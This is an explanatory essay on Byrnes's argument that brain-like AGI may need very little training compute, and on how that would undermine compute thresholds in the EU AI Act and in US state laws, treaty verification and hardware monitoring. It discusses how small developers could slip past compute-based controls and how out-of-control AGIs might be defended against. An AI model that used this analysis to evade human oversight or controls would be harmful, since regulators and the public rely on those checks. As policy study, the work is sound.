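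It isn't obvious what to train the parameters on. If an LLM trains on random samples of its own writing, nothing changes on average, because the samples follow the probabilities it already predicts. If it trains on its most likely answers, it becomes more confident in them whether they are right or wrong. An LLM could instead think for a long time and train only on its conclusions. Byrnes expects it would also learn its mistakes, make more mistakes because of them, and slowly get worse.

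Developers already use another method, reinforcement learning on problems with answers that a program can check. Byrnes thinks this adds little to what LLMs learn by imitating text. He cites a paper which found that models trained this way rarely reach an answer that the original model wouldn't have reached in a thousand attempts. Choosing one attempt in a thousand takes about 10 bits of information, while he estimates that the original training contributed hundreds or thousands of bits. He isn't sure how far to trust such papers, since researchers outside the AI companies may not know the best methods.

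These arguments are weaker when LLMs can test their ideas. A model that runs experiments can train only on the results that hold up, so it needn't learn all of its own mistakes. The gains could also build up over several rounds of training. If one round makes a one-in-a-thousand answer routine, which is a gain of about 10 bits, the next round can start from there, and ten such rounds would add about 100 bits. An LLM also wouldn't have to reinvent mathematics in a sealed building to do most paid work. Byrnes's doubts are most convincing for work where feedback is slow or unclear, which includes much of starting and running a company.

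LLMs might also find the new method, even if they can't become AGI themselves. Byrnes expects them to help only as much as other research tools have, such as the programming library PyTorch or Google's search engine. He says he might not care if LLMs did make the discovery, because he worries mainly about what happens afterwards. But in that case, AGI timelines would depend partly on how fast LLMs improve, and the need for a new paradigm might cause little delay.

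If the method needs as little compute as Byrnes believes, LLMs could find it more easily. A program can train a small network, measure how well it learns and return a score, the kind of feedback that reinforcement learning uses. If a learning algorithm needed an enormous training run to show its advantage, LLMs could test very few candidates. If it worked on ten H100s in two weeks, a company with 200,000 chips could run 20,000 tests at once. The LLMs would still need ideas worth testing, and Byrnes doubts they would have any.

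LLMs could also bring the discovery sooner by raising human researchers' yearly chance of making it. But even the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's engineers reported might do little for someone trying to understand the cortex.

The success of LLMs may also slow the search for a new paradigm by drawing researchers and money away from it. Chollet has said that OpenAI set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years, because its success led companies to stop publishing their leading research and drew attention away from other approaches.

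## What cheaper AI would mean for regulation based on compute

Laws on the most advanced AI mostly identify it by training compute. If Byrnes is right, training an AGI could take only 6e22 FLOP, the computation of a 20-year upbringing at 1e14 FLOP/s. The lowest of the main legal thresholds is about 160 times higher.

### Why the law counts operations

A developer can calculate the compute for a training run before it begins, from the size of the network and the amount of data, but nobody can reliably predict what the trained model will be able to do. Large runs are also hard to hide. Barnett says in *The Closing Window* (2026) that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, and that relatively few large data centres hold most of the world's AI computing power. Scher and Thiergart write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) that the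 supply chain for AI chips is narrow, so governments could track chips from the factory. But they describe the size of a training run as only "sometimes" a proxy for risk.

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses a systemic risk, if its training took more than 1e25 FLOP. This figure appears in the European Commission's *Article 51* and in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, which copies the law as it stood in July 2026. The Commission says the threshold is meant to cover the most advanced models, which only a handful of companies develop. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act both set their threshold at 1e26 operations, and California reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

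| System | Training compute, FLOP | Compared with the EU's 1e25 | Compared with 1e26 in California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes's headline claim | 2e22 | 500 times below | 5,000 times below |
| 20 years at 1e14 FLOP/s | 6e22 | about 160 times below | about 1,600 times below |
| 20 years at 1e15 FLOP/s | 6e23 | about 16 times below | about 160 times below |
| 20 years at 1e17 FLOP/s | 6e25 | about 6 times above | slightly below |
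| Grok 4 | 5e26 | 50 times above | 5 times above |

Even if Byrnes's estimate of the brain's speed were ten times too low, the resulting AGI would therefore still be well below both thresholds. An early version that needed 1,000 times as much compute as the brain would exceed the EU's threshold, but only until its developers made it more efficient.

Article 51 requires the Commission to change the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary. Lowering it to 6e22 FLOP would cover every training run that cost more than about $60,000 at Grok 4's price per FLOP, including those for GPT-3, which is six years old, and many models that nobody considers dangerous.

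The Commission can also classify a model as a systemic risk because of its capabilities or impact, regardless of compute, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. This could apply to a cheap AGI, but only once someone had noticed it. Byrnes thinks such a system may become superintelligent while its developers are still testing it, before any product is on sale.

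### Tens of thousands of possible developers

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes expects that once the method is known, tens of thousands of actors around the world will be able to train a superintelligence. He thinks knowing where all the giant data centres are and what code they run would help governments only marginally. He expects researchers to use ten H100s, which he considers almost impossible to track. Gaming cards are even more common. When he wrote *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* in January 2023, people had apparently already bought 130,000 RTX 4090s, mostly for home computers, though the card had been on sale for only a few months.

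The number of actors is a guess, but his conclusion doesn't depend on his lowest compute estimates. Performing 6e22 FLOP would take only about 30,000 H100-hours. To prevent this, every company that rents out chips would have to investigate customers who ordered that much.

The methods that inspectors might use in large data centres would also work badly. Scher and Thiergart describe one in which the operator keeps a record of what its chips did and inspectors verify as much of it as they can. The operator must then show that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a banned training run. A cluster of 200,000 H100s provides about 1.75 billion chip-hours a year. A run of 1e26 FLOP takes about 50 million, so inspectors could rule it out by verifying a little over 97 per cent of the record. To rule out a run of 6e22 FLOP, they would have to verify all but 0.002 per cent.

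Smaller sites would need inspection too. *Keep the Future Human*, a proposal for national and international controls on AI hardware, would apply stricter checks to any linked cluster capable of 1e18 FLOP/s, which is about 1,000 H100s at top speed. A cluster just under that limit could perform 6e22 FLOP in about 30 hours.

### Campaigns against LLMs

Byrnes wants AGI to arrive later, but he doubts that the existing campaigns for delay are helping. They focus on LLMs, while he thinks AGI will come from researchers who experiment with toy models and publish the results. These researchers can tell campaigners that they dislike LLMs too and present their own work as the safer alternative. He says almost everyone he can think of who is trying to replace LLMs with something more powerful already describes the work in words that suggest safety, such as "controllability", "robustness" or "interpretability".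 He believes that most of them sincerely but mistakenly think their work is safer, and that they will persuade regulators of this too.

Byrnes's evidence is a few examples and his impression of the field. He doesn't show that any campaign has moved money or political support to such research. He also imagines campaigners reasonably replying that people warned about AGI in general terms for decades and hardly anyone listened until the warnings were about LLMs. A campaign that slowed data centre construction would also limit the hardware overhang, though he thinks the world already has more than enough chips.

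### How efficiency wears down a limit

Barnett's *The Closing Window* examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI even if they later agreed that they should. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, bases his analysis on a treaty that Scher and others proposed in 2025. Under the treaty, countries would ban training runs above a compute threshold, move all but the smallest clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, and track new chips. They would let each other verify compliance. People could keep using existing models.

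The aim is to prevent anyone from training a "catastrophically dangerous" system. Barnett uses the term for AI that could cause a catastrophe directly, substantially help develop AI that could, or do either after modification. As algorithms improve, training such a system takes less compute, so governments have to keep lowering the threshold. Eventually it takes so little that someone could do it on a cluster too small to monitor. Barnett says control through compute would probably become infeasible at some point, for example if a single consumer graphics card were enough.

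Ordinary progress could make it possible to train a dangerous AI system on one graphics card, even without a new paradigm. Suppose the first dangerous system needs 1e26 FLOP to train. An RTX 4090 performs about 2.6e21 FLOP in a year, so the compute needed would have to fall about 38,000-fold before one card could do the training in a year. Barnett cites a range of threefold to 60-fold reductions per year, at which this would take almost ten years or about two and a half years, respectively. It could take longer than either estimate, because much of the past progress seems to have helped only large training runs.

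Barnett treats paradigms that need far less compute as a more speculative danger than ordinary progress, but one that could make regulation based on compute obsolete. He considers both kinds of progress almost impossible to reverse. Ordinary progress would give governments some years to see the compute requirement falling and lower the threshold. Byrnes's method could cut the requirement to roughly what a gaming card can supply before any government had a reason to act.

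The treaty also relies on a large gap between the compute needed to train a model and the compute needed to run it, and such a paradigm would narrow that gap. Today, training a frontier model takes thousands of times more chips than running one copy, so governments can restrict training without restricting use. If the new paradigm matched the brain, training would take only about 20 times as much compute as running the system for a year. Anyone with 20 machines that could each run an AGI might therefore train a new one in a year, if the machines could pool what they learned.

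### Limits on algorithm research

For these reasons, the proposed treaty would also restrict research that raises general AI capabilities or makes it easier to spread training across distant clusters. Barnett thinks governments would need some limits of this kind to restrain AI for more than a few months. He would keep them narrow, so that work on safe, specialized AI could continue.

Enforcement would rely more on monitoring people than on monitoring hardware. Governments could keep track of researchers and interview them regularly. Scher and Thiergart name algorithmic progress as one of the core difficulties in verifying any agreement, but they consider interviews and whistleblower programmes likely to be effective and note that both have strong precedents. Barnett adds that few people can currently advance the frontier, so a government would struggle to recruit them for a secret project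 unnoticed. But researchers could move to countries that refused to cooperate, and countries might not let inspectors into classified programmes. Monitoring people would also achieve much less if AI systems learned to do the research themselves.

Barnett's advantage of small numbers applies to frontier LLM research, but the person who finds a brain-like learning method might be a neuroscientist or a student whom no inspector had interviewed. Byrnes thinks rules against playing with toy models and publishing the results are so unlikely that discussing them is a waste of time. He finds it hard to imagine governments treating such papers like nuclear secrets, and mentions that the United States once restricted the export of an algorithm. The restrictions failed to stop it from spreading, and the courts struck them down as unconstitutional.

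A treaty might change what is politically possible, particularly after a disaster. Even then, governments would have to decide which of thousands of small experiments mattered. If the method looked as unimportant beforehand as Byrnes expects, officials would probably overlook it like everyone else.

### The advantage of having the most compute

Cheaper training doesn't necessarily put small groups level with large companies. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe the result of spending money on training compute as two steps:

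performance = A(H(money))

Here H converts money into FLOP, and A converts FLOP into the performance of the trained model. Both improve over time, which has two effects. The "access effect" is that a given level of performance costs less, so more people can afford it. For example, training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The "performance effect" is that a given sum buys better performance, which also benefits those who spend the most. Large developers therefore tend to reach each new capability first, including the dangerous ones, which gives them and their governments some time to prepare before others catch up.

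How much time they have depends on how suddenly efficiency improves. Suppose that a dangerous capability takes 1e27 FLOP with today's methods, and that three developers keep their compute budgets fixed:

| Developer's compute, FLOP | Wait if efficiency rises tenfold a year | Wait after a single 100,000-fold improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 5e26 (a company like xAI) | about 4 months | none |
| 1e24 (a smaller company) | 3 years | none |
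| 1e22 (an individual) | 5 years | none |

If progress is gradual, the individual reaches the capability more than four and a half years after the largest company, but with the sudden improvement all three reach it together. If the new method keeps improving with compute, the company can still use its 50,000 times greater budget to train a far better system, but it has had no time to build defences.

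The calculation assumes that everyone learns of the improvement at once. Pilz and colleagues note that the largest developers increasingly keep their advances secret, which extends their lead. In Byrnes's scenario, secrecy could instead protect a small group. He argues in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* that a start-up or university group might find the method and bring it to human level on the hardware it already had, rather than adapting it to the world's largest cluster. Companies with huge clusters could soon overtake the group if it published early, but without the method their chips would be no help.

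Large developers could use their lead for defence. Pilz and colleagues suggest that advanced models could find security flaws before attackers exploited them with weaker ones. Even if better training stopped producing better models, large developers could run many more copies. But Pilz and colleagues warn that some capabilities favour the attacker. For example, a very good protein model may not find a cure for a toxin designed with a somewhat weaker model. Such models needn't be large. Training DeepMind's protein predictor AlphaFold took about 1e20 FLOP, 100,000 times less than the EU's threshold.

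### Harms that don't depend on who leads

Byrnes answers that the ability to cause a pandemic or wreck an ecosystem depends mainly on absolute capability, so a small group's AGI might be able to do either even if it were far weaker than a large company's. The stronger AGI would prevent this only if its owners used it to protect everyone else, and he doubts they would. He compares the situation to gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous. He says the world has plenty of clever people and powerful institutions, but they haven't banned it. The comparison is imperfect because experts disagree about whether to ban such research, and they might agree more readily about an AGI that was designing plagues.

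Byrnes's other reasons seem stronger. The abstract of *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022) lists attackers' advantage, limited resources and people's reluctance to trust even a well-behaved AGI with their defence. Pilz and colleagues give practical examples of the last problem. An AI protecting computer networks might need access to sensitive systems and permission to act without human approval. One protecting people from manipulation might have to read their private messages.

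Pilz and colleagues accept much of this. They say that defences and control of compute may both be inadequate if AI lets individuals do great harm or if nobody can control the AI itself, and that governments might then have to stop people from developing it. They also suggest restricting the other things an attacker would need, for example by controlling laboratory equipment and checking orders for synthetic DNA. These measures would work whether the attacker's AI had needed 1e20 or 1e26 FLOP, but they protect against only one kind of attack.

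### Rules for developers, secrecy and early research

Governments could regulate developers based on their conduct or their systems' capabilities. Barnett recommends requiring developers to report capabilities and incidents, and legally protecting employees who speak out. He also suggests outside audits and permanent inspectors like those at American nuclear plants. In *Beyond Compute*, Watson proposes judging systems by several weighted factors, including the software built around a model and unconventional hardware.

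The main difficulty would be finding the developers. Inspectors can live at a nuclear plant because regulators know where it is, but a dozen researchers with rented chips and no product may not attract attention. Testing would also be hard. Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to go on learning after training, so a system might lack a dangerous skill when tested and learn it a month later.

Keeping the algorithm secret could limit how many people can build such a system. Byrnes thinks a deliberate slowdown would require excellent secrecy and one group or consortium far ahead of everyone else. That group could use its lead to test the system in small steps. He expects this to gain months at best, and doesn't predict that anyone will do it. An algorithm is hard to keep secret because employees can take the idea to another company, and someone else may discover it independently. Secrecy would also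 keep outside researchers from assessing the risks or working on safety.

Byrnes prefers to do the safety research before the method exists. He works on how to give brain-like AGI good motives, and wants researchers to have test procedures ready while the method still looks irrelevant. He thinks the new AIs would help too late, because once they were good enough to do so, they could easily invent superintelligence. In the meantime, researchers can at least study the brain.

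Researchers would be designing safeguards for a machine before anyone understands how it works. Some of their work may not apply if the first successful method differs much from the brain's, and if the method is very similar, the research might help someone build it sooner. A solution would also have to be cheap and simple enough for tens of thousands of developers to adopt, including those regulators could not find.
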